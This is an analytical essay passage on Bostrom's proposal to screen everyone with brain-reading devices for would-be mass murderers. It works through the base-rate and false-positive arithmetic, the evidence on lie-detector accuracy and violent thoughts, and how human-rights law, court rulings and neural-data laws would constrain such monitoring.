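Nobody has measured how many people would destroy a city if they could. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, whom punishment doesn't deter. In a world of 8 billion, that means more than 8,000 people. Suppose there are exactly 8,000, all of them are planning an attack, and the device has 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate. It would find 7,920 plotters and miss 80. It would also flag about 80 million innocent people, which is roughly 10,000 for each plotter it finds and about seven times the world's current prison population of 11 million.

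So if the device flags Daniel, the probability that he is a plotter is only about 1 in 10,000. This is easy to confuse with the probability that the device would flag him if he were a plotter, which is 99 per cent. The flag is still strong evidence, since it makes him about a hundred times more likely to be a plotter, but he was extremely unlikely to be one to begin with.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. Some members of the residual may have no current plan, and a device that detects present intentions should not flag them. If only a tenth of the residual have a plan, the device flags about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter it finds. If the residual is ten people in a million instead of one, and all of them have plans, the number falls to about 1,000.

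The same arithmetic applies to digital persons such as Ruth. At this base rate, 10 million of them would include 10 plotters, and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag 100,000 innocent ones. Ruth's overseers might make fewer errors because they can read her more accurately, but they would need to show that before citing safety as a reason to screen every digital person.

### A hundred innocent people per plotter

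Bostrom predicts that if easy nukes had already destroyed a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for incarcerating a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter to prevent another attack. He is predicting public opinion, not recommending the policy. He also says a state might lock up anyone whom some unreliable indicators give a more than 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. The two figures are nearly the same, because one plotter among 101 prisoners is just under 1 per cent.

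We can work out how accurate the device would have to be to reach that ratio. When plotters are very rare, the number of innocent people flagged for each plotter found is approximately *f* / (*s* × *b*). Setting this equal to 100 gives

*f* = 100 × 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.000099,

or about 1 in 10,000. The device would have to raise a hundred times fewer false alarms than the one in the example without missing any more plotters. With sensitivity fixed at 99 per cent, the possibilities look like this:

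| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per plotter found |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

### Reading everyone every day

These figures are for a single reading of each person. Under the strong version of the proposal, the device reads continuously, so it can make new mistakes every day. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 innocent person in 10,000 each day, and its errors on different days are independent. The probability that an innocent person goes a year without a false alarm is 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 96.4 per cent. The other 3.6 per cent, nearly 290 million people, would be wrongly flagged at least once.

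If the device produced a new result every waking hour at the same error rate, about 44 per cent of innocent people would set off an alarm within a year. It would need a daily false-positive rate of about 1 in 3.65 million to wrongly flag only 1 person in 10,000 per year.

Independent errors would also make plotters easier to catch over time. A plotter with a 1 per cent chance of escaping notice each day would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping it two days running, and one who planned for three weeks would almost certainly set off the device.

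But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because some people are harder to test than others. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the traditional lie detector, gives the example of truthful people who may seem deceptive because they are very anxious about the test. Brain Fingerprinting is an EEG test that looks for signs that someone recognises the details of an incident. *Detection of concealed knowledge via the ERP‐based technique Brain Fingerprinting* reports that, in separate tests, it wrongly classified the same participant as knowing about two different incidents.

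If every error depended entirely on the person, the device would flag the same 800,000 innocent people every day. It would also miss the same 80 plotters every day, however long they planned. These might be people who picture their plans instead of putting them into words. The real yearly total of wrongly flagged people would probably be between 800,000 and 290 million.

An agency could stop responding to people who repeatedly set off false alarms. That would spare anxious people, but it would give a plotter a reason to set off a few false alarms first.

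### What a second check can repair

A sensible government would investigate the people the device flagged before jailing them. Suppose investigators check each of them with a second method, which also has 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and whose errors are independent of the first. The number of innocent people under suspicion falls from 80 million to 800,000, so the second check alone achieves Bostrom's ratio. But it also clears about 79 of the 7,920 plotters whom the device flagged, and it can't find the 80 whom the device missed, so about 159 plotters now escape.

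The second check has to use different evidence for its errors to be independent, because scanning Daniel again may just repeat the mistake. In the glass bomb case, investigators could search his home for a suspicious arrangement of metal and batteries. In the heater case, they would find only a heater, which everyone has. Investigators therefore have the least evidence for checking a brain monitor's result in the scenario where the monitor is most needed.

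They could ask Daniel to explain himself, but people are bad at recognising lies. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* reports an experiment in which human judges were right 46.47 per cent of the time, which it describes as in line with earlier findings. An algorithm was right 66.86 per cent of the time, so it was still wrong about one time in three.

If each check took two working days, 80 million checks would keep more than 700,000 investigators busy for a year, and a plotter might act before they reached him. According to the National Research Council, employers who use polygraphs to look for spies face the same problem. These employers can either stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees, or spend heavily on investigations to find the few real threats among those who fail the test.

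Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system could crowd-source some of this work. When the software flagged something suspicious, it would send the anonymised video to 100 random citizens, and the authorities would see it if at least 10 voted for further investigation. With 80 million alerts, citizens would have to complete 8 billion reviews, about one for every person on Earth. If the feeds came from brain monitors, each alert would show a stranger's thoughts to 100 people.

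A state can reduce the harm of false alarms by responding to suspicion more mildly. Bostrom mentions that it could merely bar people it only weakly suspects from the equipment and materials they would need, or make only people on a long list "of heightened concern" wear freedom tags. A technician wrongly barred from a pathogen laboratory for a month suffers much less than one wrongly imprisoned. Barring access works less well when the dangerous equipment is something every home has, such as a heater.

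Investigators can also test a group with a higher base rate of plotters. If one of the 200 buyers of a suspicious part in the earlier example means harm, a test with 99 per cent sensitivity and a 1 per cent false-positive rate would flag about two innocent buyers and very probably the plotter. Each flagged person would then have about a one in three chance of being the plotter. The test could be quite useful here, even though it is nearly useless for screening the world. This favours testing on suspicion, as in the weak version of the proposal, over reading everyone.

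### When one missed plotter is enough

The benefit of finding 7,920 out of 8,000 plotters depends on how much damage each one could do. If each could destroy one city, the screen would prevent nearly all of the destruction. But if a single attacker is enough to devastate civilization, as in some Type-1 cases, any of the 80 who remain could still do so.

A device with 99 per cent sensitivity has practically no chance of catching all 8,000 plotters. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching them all, it would need a sensitivity of about 99.9987 per cent, or roughly one miss per 76,000 plotters. This assumes that errors are independent and covers only one group of 8,000, while a permanent system would also have to catch every new plotter who appeared.

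Designers could catch more plotters by lowering the device's threshold for flagging someone, but this would also increase false alarms. Stephen Fienberg, the statistician who chaired the polygraph review, explained the trade-off in an IT World Canada article. If the threshold for deception is too low, examiners label many truthful people as deceptive, and if it is too high, they label too many deceptive people as truthful. Better technology could reduce both kinds of error, but moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

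### How accurate lie detectors have been

No one has tested a device that detects plans for mass murder. The closest evidence comes from tests for lies and hidden knowledge, which are probably easier to study because researchers can tell volunteers what to lie about or conceal.

The polygraph measures bodily responses, such as changes in heart rate, while someone answers questions. The National Research Council examined 52 sets of laboratory data and found a median accuracy index of 0.86. This index is the probability that a randomly chosen liar gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test would give 1. The panel concluded that polygraph results correlate with deception in controlled situations, but called the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

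An index of 0.86 sounds high, but it falls far short of what screening needs. If the scores of liars and truthful people both follow bell curves of the same width, the two averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* cites a nearly identical gap, 1.55 standard deviations, for tests that use sweating to detect hidden knowledge. From the polygraph figure we can estimate what would happen if such a test worked as well on plotters as on laboratory liars:

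| Test and setting | Plotters found, out of 8,000 | Innocent people flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Polygraph, set to catch 99 per cent of plotters | 7,920 | 6.3 billion |
| Polygraph, set to flag 1 innocent person in 10,000 | about 110 | 800,000 |
| Forced-choice test | 2,480 | 400 million |

The last row uses a questionnaire that flags people who avoid the right answers so often that they score worse than chance. *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment* reports that it identified 86 of 277 liars (31 per cent) at a setting that cleared 95 per cent of truthful people.

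The polygraph is more accurate when investigators ask about a particular crime. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the news release for the review, says the test can then distinguish lies from truth well above chance, but advises the federal government not to rely on it to screen employees for spies. The Department of Energy later narrowed its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Concentrating tests on the most sensitive jobs makes sense if spies are more common there, because it raises the base rate of spies among those tested.

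Tests that measure the brain directly face a similar problem. *Belief or disbelief in feedback influences the detection efficiency* explains that investigators using a concealed information test might show a suspect a knife, a gun, a brick and a rope. If the murderer used a knife and the public doesn't know this, only someone who knows about the crime should respond differently to the knife. Brain Fingerprinting applies this idea to EEG.

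The independent evaluation of Brain Fingerprinting involved 28 students and 12 parolees. The researchers found that the test was highly accurate outside field conditions, but they rejected its promoters' claim of 100 per cent accuracy because it wrongly flagged two fully cooperative people who knew nothing about the incident in question. Even if all 40 participants had known nothing about it, two errors would be a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 500 times the rate needed for Bostrom's ratio. The sample is so small that the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

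The test also depends on a secret that only the guilty know, and before an attack there may be no such secret. In the heater case, the newspapers have printed the dial sequence, so a recognition test would flag everyone who has read it.

*Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes two ways to use fMRI. Examiners can look for signs that a suspect finds a picture of the crime scene familiar, or for signs of mental conflict, on the assumption that the truth comes naturally and a liar has to suppress it. To use the second method for screening, officials would have to put everyone in a scanner and ask whether they were planning an attack. Daniel isn't answering questions while a device silently monitors him at work, so there may be no lie to detect.

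Small studies also can't show that a test is accurate enough, and fMRI studies of lying usually scan a few dozen people. If researchers scan 50 truthful people without a false alarm, the true false-positive rate could still be about 6 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to test about 30,000 truthful people without a false alarm.

### How common violent thoughts are

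Even a device that read thoughts perfectly would raise many false alarms if it treated violent thoughts as plans. When researchers at Arizona State University asked people whether they had ever fantasised about murdering someone, 73 per cent of men and 66 per cent of women said yes, according to the psychologist Julia Shaw. In a second study the figures were 79 and 58 per cent. Crabb found in *The material culture of homicidal fantasies* that most of the fantasies students described were reactions to frustrating or threatening encounters with other people.

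Narrower questions give lower numbers. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers 1 June 2026* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of 7,034 American adults, in which 3.3 per cent had "seriously thought about shooting another person" in the past year and 7.3 per cent had seriously thought about it at some point in their lives. If the yearly rate held worldwide, which is doubtful, about 264 million people would have had such thoughts in the past year, or 33,000 for every plotter in the example.

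Many people also have violent thoughts they don't want. *Maternal unwanted and intrusive thoughts of infant-related harm, obsessive-compulsive disorder and depression* reports that as many as half of all new mothers have unwanted, often very upsetting thoughts of harming their baby on purpose. A thought detector could therefore flag tens of millions of mothers a year. The paper adds that if such thoughts don't predict harm, there is no need for drastic responses such as intense monitoring of the mother or taking the baby away.

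The content of a thought may not show what kind of thought it is. *Involuntary Cognitions in Everyday Life* describes an early study in which clinicians read descriptions of obsessions and tried to tell which came from patients. They often failed to recognise the patients' obsessions, which resembled other people's but were longer, more frequent and harder to dismiss. The device might therefore need to measure how often a thought returns and how Daniel feels about it, as well as what it is about.

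Violent thoughts still have some value as evidence. Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, note that researchers frequently find a persistent preoccupation with grievance, revenge and killing in convicted murderers and terrorists, and that a widely used risk assessment covers such thoughts. But these findings don't show what share of people with such thoughts are offenders. Suppose every plotter has seriously thought about shooting someone, and so have 3.3 per cent of innocent people. Learning that Daniel has had the thought would raise the probability that he is a plotter from 1 in a million to about 1 in 30,000.

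It would help to distinguish unwanted violent thoughts from the violent scenarios that some people rehearse willingly. Fernandez, Daffern and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring predictors of aggressive intrusive thoughts and aggressive scripts*, say that experts assume the two have very different implications for the risk of violence, but that the concepts overlap and too little research exists to justify the assumption. Even a willing rehearsal needn't be a plan, since someone who imagines attacking his boss may be working out why it would be a terrible idea.

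Far fewer people report planning a murder than thinking about one. In *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,726 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18 about the previous six months. Thoughts of murder were reported by 9.9 per cent, plans by 2.8 per cent, preparations by 1.3 per cent and attempts by 0.6 per cent. Among these pupils, a device that flagged every murderous thought would have flagged about 16 pupils for each one who reported an attempt. These are teenagers' own reports, and the figures for adults may be quite different.

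Among American adults who had thought of shooting someone, 8 per cent had taken a gun to a particular place with a possible shooting in mind, according to Gavin, in *Thoughts don’t kill people, but study suggests options for keeping guns from doing so*. A camera could record that behaviour. Another 21 per cent had told somebody, who could have warned the police without any device.

To detect a plan, a device would have to establish that Daniel has decided to act, still intends to, and has a feasible way to do it. Whether the state may punish him for such a decision is a separate moral question. In the heater case, someone can imagine the act without being close to deciding on it. On the morning the newspapers print the dial sequence, most of Daniel's neighbours will probably look at their own heaters and imagine turning the dial. Those who know that a device is monitoring for that thought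 may find it especially hard to stop thinking it.

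## Checking the proposal against human rights and neural data law

Imagining a turn of the dial isn't a crime, and human rights lawyers widely agree that no government may make it one. They agree much less about whether a government may monitor people's brains to find out who is imagining it. Treaties on freedom of thought come closest to answering this, and courts have dealt with the narrower question of forced tests on suspects. The newer laws on neural data (information obtained from a person's nervous system) mostly restrict companies, so a government could monitor everyone's brain without breaking many of them.

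### A right with no exceptions

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 states have joined, gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Lawyers divide what it protects into two parts. The forum externum is what people do with their beliefs, such as worshipping or teaching. The forum internum is the inner sphere in which they form and hold thoughts.

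Under Article 18(3), states may limit by law how people manifest a religion or belief if this is necessary to protect public safety, order, health or morals, or other people's rights. The Covenant has no such clause for thought itself. Article 4 allows a state to suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but never those in Article 18. *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, concludes that states can never lawfully interfere with freedom of thought.

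The cameras in Bostrom's freedom tag would mainly affect privacy, and Article 17 forbids only "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with it. A government could argue that a clear law authorised the cameras and that they were necessary and proportionate to the danger. It might well lose, but a court would have to consider its evidence about exploding heaters. If reading Daniel's brain interferes with his freedom of thought, that evidence is irrelevant, because the court wouldn't weigh his freedom against the city's safety, however many people lived there.

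A judge who thought this result was wrong couldn't make an exception. She could reach a different result only by deciding that the device hadn't read a "thought", or that reading it wasn't interference. The outcome would therefore depend on what those words mean, and international law doesn't define "thought". Shaheed reports that the legal scholar Nita Farahany reserves the word for rich, substantive content and excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others reply that emotions are integral to thinking.

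Farahany's definition probably wouldn't cover a headband that detects tired drivers, but almost any definition would cover Daniel's plan to destroy a city. Shaheed counts unexecuted intentions among the thoughts that states must not punish, and he notes that the European Court of Human Rights has accepted that an intention to vote for a party could be a thought.

Some people want to widen the definition to cover diaries and internet searches, arguing that we do part of our thinking outside our heads. Shaheed warns that protecting these absolutely would cause complications, for instance in the justice system. Police could presumably no longer read a murderer's diary, and the freedom tag's cameras would be unlawful whenever they recorded Daniel writing in his own diary. Shaheed points out that the right to privacy already gives such material qualified protection.

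The regional treaties protect freedom of thought less strongly. The American Convention on Human Rights combines thought and expression in one article, and freedom of thought is apparently not absolute there, according to Shaheed. The European Convention doesn't list freedom of thought among the rights that a state may never suspend. However, a European government that suspends rights in an emergency must still respect its other treaties, including the Covenant.

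The Covenant also has limited legal force in some countries. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main articles would not take effect in American courts without further legislation, so Daniel couldn't sue directly under Article 18 if he lived in Ohio.

### Whether reading alone is a violation

The main legal dispute about the proposal is whether the state violates Article 18 if it reads and stores Daniel's thoughts but does nothing else. He keeps his job, and nobody tries to change his mind.

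The best authority for saying that it does is General Comment No. 22, issued in 1993 by the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the Covenant. It states that no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts. Shaheed takes this to imply that mental privacy is a core attribute of freedom of thought. That rule applies whatever the state does with the thoughts afterwards.

On a practical level, a state may also be unable to read thoughts without influencing them. Shaheed cites research suggesting that people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching. Some writers go further and claim that people under thorough digital surveillance censor what they write, then whom they meet and what they read, and eventually what they think. Daniel's neighbours would be an example, since they try hard not to think about their heaters.

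The opposing argument starts from the same sentence, which the Committee based on Articles 18(2) and 17. Article 18(2) forbids coercion that would impair someone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief, and a silent device doesn't obviously do that, since Daniel can still believe whatever he likes. Article 17 is the ordinary right to privacy, which has limits. Shaheed himself presents the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts as one of four "possible" attributes of the right to freedom of thought, and says that relatively little about the core of that right is clear except that it is absolutely protected.

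It would be a weak argument for a government to add that it never compels Daniel to reveal anything because the device takes the information without his help. Under that argument, he would have absolute protection when an official demands an answer but much less when the government uses a machine to get the same information.

Case law offers little guidance on freedom of thought. By 2021, according to Shaheed, the Committee had considered the right in at most one case, and the European Court had avoided the subject. In that case, *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), a man convicted under a national security law spent 13 years in solitary confinement. The prison system offered better treatment to prisoners who renounced their political opinions, and he refused. The Committee found a violation, but the state had been pressing him to change his beliefs and profess new ones, so a state that only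 monitored people's brains could argue that its conduct was different.

Later UN work leans towards treating compelled reading as a violation. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) affirms a right not to reveal one's thoughts. It describes using brain-reading techniques on detained or imprisoned people as clearly a form of prohibited pressure, and considers punishment for unexpressed or inferred thoughts unlawful in all circumstances. But it also discusses mental privacy under the ordinary right to privacy, which states may sometimes interfere with in the interests of society, and calls for more work on how the two rights fit together.

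Ligthart and Istace (2025) are more cautious in *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights and the Responsible Use*, a Geneva Academy working paper. They hold that Article 18 protects only "some aspects" of mental privacy, and they mention its ban on using force to reveal unexpressed thoughts or religious adherence. They think using neurotechnology in criminal justice requires consent "in principle". They write that using it without consent carries a serious risk of violating human rights, but not that it always does.

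The UN Human Rights Council's *Neurotechnology and human rights* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, uses the broadest language. It emphasises that all neurotechnological interventions on humans should always require free and informed consent, which people can withdraw at any time. Taken literally, this rules out even the weak version of the proposal, because it would let Daniel take off his headset whenever he wanted. But the sentence is in the preamble, and the Council's resolutions don't bind states as a treaty does.

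The UN hasn't finished this work. In the same resolution, the Council asked the Advisory Committee to write guidelines on neurotechnology for the Council's sixty-fourth session, expected in early 2027. The Council has also asked states to submit material for a report by the Secretary-General that will cover neurotechnology in the justice system, according to GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*.

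The view that compelled reading violates Article 18 has the better support, at least when the device reads plans and beliefs. The Committee's clearest statement on the subject favors this view. But no international court has decided the question, and a court could still narrow the right by ruling that some brain data aren't thoughts.

Under the strong version, the state could also detain Daniel on the reading alone. Shaheed's description of the right covers sanctions as well as punishments, so the right could still apply even if the government called the detention prevention. The Advisory Committee lists pre-emptive decisions taken before any action among the dangers. Shaheed also writes that a state may violate the right whether or not it identified the thought accurately, so an innocent person wrongly flagged by the device might have as good a claim as a plotter.

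Ruth's position is much less certain, because the Covenant's drafters weren't thinking of people who run on computers. If a court accepted that "everyone" includes her, Article 18 would protect her thoughts as it protects Daniel's, and routinely reading them would be unlawful. The state would then have to equalize their treatment by relaxing her inspection. If the court decided that she had no rights under the Covenant, she couldn't use it to demand equal treatment. Neither ruling would give the state a reason to monitor Daniel.

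### India's ban on forced brain tests

The clearest judgment on compelled brain tests comes from the Supreme Court of India. Indian investigators had been using three techniques on suspects and witnesses who hadn't consented. One was the polygraph, and another was narcoanalysis, in which a doctor injects sodium pentothal to lower the subject's inhibitions and make him talk. The third, the Brain Electrical Activation Profile, is a recognition test much like Brain Fingerprinting.

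Judges had begun to rely on such tests. Shaheed mentions an Indian court that in 2008 accepted brain evidence that a defendant had lied about her memories of a murder, and sentenced her to life in prison. Two years later, in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka*, Chief Justice Balakrishnan ruled for a three-judge bench on several appeals about the techniques.

The authorities argued that the tests did no bodily harm, that police would use the results only to find leads, and that the tests were gentler than the beatings some officers allegedly relied on. A lower court had also reasoned that a brain test doesn't force anyone to testify, because the subject doesn't have to speak.

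The Supreme Court rejected all of this. Article 20(3) of the Indian Constitution protects people accused of offences from having to be witnesses against themselves, and the Court held that this extends to suspects and witnesses during an investigation. It also held that the results of all three tests are "testimonial", because the tests forcibly convey what a person knows. Forcing someone to take them also violates the right to personal liberty in Article 21, intrudes on mental privacy and amounts to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

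The Court therefore ruled that nobody may be forced to undergo the techniques, "whether in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise". Because of the words "or otherwise", an agency that made monitoring compulsory couldn't escape the ruling by saying it was preventing crimes rather than investigating them. The Court noted that test results could harm people in ways unrelated to criminal penalties.

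The government had also raised the hypothetical "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner knows where a bomb is hidden. The Court answered that the rights at stake have no emergency exception and that judges have no power to create one. It added that the tests may be of little use in a crisis because they take time and skill. It also saw no principle for limiting them to terrible crimes once investigators had the discretion to use them. Investigators had already been using them regardless of how serious the offence was.

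Better technology would weaken some of this reasoning. A perfect decoder would remove the concern about reliability, and a fast one would remove the concern about time. But the Court described the right against self-incrimination as protecting both the reliability of statements and people's freedom to choose whether to make them, and neither improvement would restore Daniel's choice to remain silent.

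The judgment also quotes a 1999 case in which the Supreme Court of Israel ruled on the violent interrogation of terrorism suspects. The court held that an interrogator might plead necessity afterwards as a defence, but that the state couldn't use necessity to authorise such methods in advance. The same distinction would apply to the heater case. A court might excuse a police officer who forced a brain scan on Daniel with an hour to spare, but it wouldn't follow that a legislature could make everyone wear a scanner in case a similar emergency arose.

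The Indian ruling allows voluntary tests if the subject has access to a lawyer and consents before a magistrate. Even then, the results can't be used as evidence, although the prosecution can use anything the police find with the help of those results. The weak version of the proposal also involves a judge and doesn't allow reliance on brain data alone, but it replaces Daniel's consent with the judge's approval, so it would fail in India as clearly as the strong version.

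### What American courts have left open

The United States Supreme Court has never ruled on a compelled brain test. Two of its decisions about other parts of the body show why such a ruling would be hard to predict.

In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), a police officer told a doctor to take blood from a driver who was in hospital after a crash. The doctor took it despite the driver's refusal, and the prosecution used the alcohol reading to convict him. The Fifth Amendment provides that nobody may be compelled to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this protection covers only evidence of a "testimonial or communicative nature". Blood is physical evidence, so the state could compel him to supply it.

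Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, also warned that lie detector tests, which measure bodily responses during questioning, may really be attempts to get testimony. He wrote that compelling someone to take one would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment". The case wasn't about lie detectors, so later courts don't have to follow this remark.

A recording of Daniel's brain fits both halves of the opinion. A prosecutor could compare it to blood, because his neurons produce electrical signals whether or not he wants them to. His lawyer could reply that the state wants the recording for what it reveals about his knowledge and intentions. The lawyer's argument seems better when the device decodes a plan, and the prosecutor's seems better when it only detects a seizure. The Indian court took the lawyer's view, as do Ligthart and Istace, who argue that under international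 law a state may not compel suspects to take brain-based memory or lie-detection tests.

The monitoring might continue even if Daniel's lawyer won, because the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination concerns criminal cases. In *Chavez v. Martinez* (2003), four justices concluded that the police don't violate it by forcing a statement out of someone if no prosecutor uses the statement against him. On that view, an agency could read Daniel's intention and take away his heater without violating that protection, as long as it never put him on trial.

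Compulsory monitoring would still have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The blood draw in *Schmerber* was reasonable partly because the officer had good grounds for suspicion, the alcohol was disappearing and the procedure was routine. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), Virginia wanted surgeons to remove a bullet from a robbery suspect's chest because it might have come from the victim's gun. The Court refused, finding that the medical risk and the intrusion on the man's privacy and bodily integrity outweighed the state's need for the bullet, which was small given its other evidence.

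*Winston* counts heavily against brain implants. If a state may not operate on a suspect to recover a bullet, it can hardly operate on 300 million people who aren't suspects. A headset involves no surgery and hardly any medical risk, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the exposure of someone's thoughts when the body is unharmed, and neither case settles that.

Both men were also suspects, whereas Daniel isn't. American courts sometimes allow searches without suspicion, such as those at airports. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down police checkpoints that stopped drivers to look for drugs, but added that a suitably designed roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A government could cite this in the week after someone published the dial sequence. The ruling would be a poor precedent for a permanent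 system, though, because the Court had in mind a particular attack, not the possibility that somebody might plan one some day.

### Who has to obey the neural data laws

Chile, the usual starting point for neural data law, amended its Constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Under the amendment, the legislature must regulate how technology is used on people and give special protection to brain activity and the information drawn from it. The Advisory Committee describes this as a right to mental privacy and integrity, but the text is less direct. The amendment binds the Chilean state but leaves the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" to ordinary legislation, so a government could try to pass a statute allowing court-ordered brain readings.

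The Supreme Court of Chile applied the amendment in *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023). Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company stored his brain data in its cloud and wouldn't let him export the recordings unless he paid for a better licence. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the Chilean health and customs authorities to examine the device. The ruling was an important win for consumers, but because the defendant was a company, the Court didn't have to consider what the state may collect.

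At least four US states have added neural data to existing privacy laws: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Connecticut's change took effect in July 2026. Colorado generally requires a company to get consent before it processes sensitive data, whereas California gives people a right to limit what a business does with it. Colorado's definition also refers to data used or intended for identification. On one reading, that excludes data from a headset that decodes the thoughts of a wearer whose identity is already known.

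None of these differences would help Daniel against a monitoring agency. California's law applies to businesses, and Colorado's and Connecticut's are also consumer laws. Montana extended a genetic testing law to companies that handle neurotechnology data. These laws don't shield a company's records from the state. California's expressly leaves businesses free to comply with other laws and court orders. If the legislature required every headset maker to send its recordings to the police, a company that obeyed wouldn't break the privacy law.

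The MIND Act, a bill that three Democratic US senators introduced in September 2025, wouldn't ban compulsory brain monitoring even if it passed. It would mainly direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend rules. It would also lead to guidance on how federal agencies use neurotechnology, which might eventually restrain the government a little.

California's Assembly Bill 1221, proposed in 2025, would stop employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data. A rule like this might protect Daniel at the post office. It wouldn't protect him from the police, even if it covered public employers, because it would regulate the state only as an employer.

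France restricts the state further. Its Civil Code allows brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court, and since 2021 it has excluded functional imaging, such as fMRI, from court evidence. The person must consent in writing and can withdraw consent at any time. Compulsory fMRI scans would plainly break these rules. A government might argue that EEG isn't "imaging", but the purpose of the rules would count against that argument.

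The European Union's AI Act also binds public authorities. It bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The strong version would probably violate this ban by reading people's traits and risks. The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment based on objective facts linked to criminal activity, so the weak version, which starts from outside evidence, might avoid it.

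The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data. It bans these systems in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but elsewhere it only regulates them as high-risk. It puts police lie detectors in the high-risk category too. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and an agency looking for people who want to destroy cities would claim that exemption. The Advisory Committee worries that exceptions for national security and law enforcement may leave people with too little protection against misuse of neurotechnology.

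UNESCO's members adopted the broadest international text, a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, in November 2025. According to a summary by UNESCO's Canadian, German and British national commissions, the Recommendation prohibits any explicit or implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. Countries should also ensure nobody uses the technology for social control, enforcing political conformity, or "arbitrary and/or unlawful surveillance of mental states".

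A government could exploit that last phrase by arguing that surveillance approved by parliament is neither arbitrary nor unlawful. The data rules, as the summary describes them, leave a similar opening because they require either an opt-in or "a legal basis" for collecting neural data. The ban on coercion is much harder to avoid, because a law that makes Daniel wear a headset coerces him to use neurotechnology. But UNESCO recommendations are guidance for governments, and Daniel couldn't enforce one in court.

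The same is true of the OECD, whose 2019 recommendation was the first international document specifically on neurotechnology, and of the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission. Their papers may influence later laws but don't create duties that a court would enforce. The table shows how little of this activity limits the state:

| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds | Would it stop compulsory monitoring? |
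|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitutional amendment | In force since 2021 | The state, and companies through the courts | Possibly; the details depend on legislation |
| *Girardi v. Emotiv* | Decided in 2023 | The company and two Chilean authorities | No |
| Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut laws | In force | Mainly companies | No |
| MIND Act | Bill introduced in 2025 | Nobody yet | No |
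| California's AB 1221 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Nobody yet; it targets employers | No |
| French Civil Code | In force | The state and private bodies | Yes, for brain imaging |
| EU AI Act | Ban on crime prediction in force | Public authorities and companies | Partly, with an exemption for national security |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted in 2025 | Nobody legally; it guides governments | No, though it condemns coercion |

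### What a government would have to amend

A government that wanted the weak version would have to justify both the order to accept a device and the later reading. For the order, it could cite *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a law that required healthy adults to be vaccinated against smallpox during an outbreak, for the safety of others. The penalty for refusing was a five-dollar fine, and the state did not vaccinate Jacobson by force. A fine that small wouldn't persuade many plotters to wear a headset. Vaccination also protected the person who received it and gave the police no information about them.

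The amendments required would differ a good deal between the two versions:

| Law | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant | Article 18, if compelled reading violates it; otherwise the state must show that universal devices are necessary and proportionate | Article 18, and probably Article 9, which forbids arbitrary detention |
| Indian Constitution | Articles 20(3) and 21 | The same |
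| United States Constitution | Perhaps nothing for a removable headset, if prosecutors never use the readings | At least the Fourth Amendment |
| Chilean Constitution | Perhaps nothing, if a statute sets strict conditions | The protection of brain activity, and probably the right to personal liberty |
| French Civil Code | The consent rule for brain imaging | The same |
| American consumer privacy laws | Nothing | Nothing |

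The entries marked "perhaps" are guesses about cases that no court has heard. They also depend on the weak version staying weak. A judge who expected a later government to switch the devices on more often might refuse to approve them at all, as the Indian court refused to allow forced tests even if they were limited to terrible crimes.

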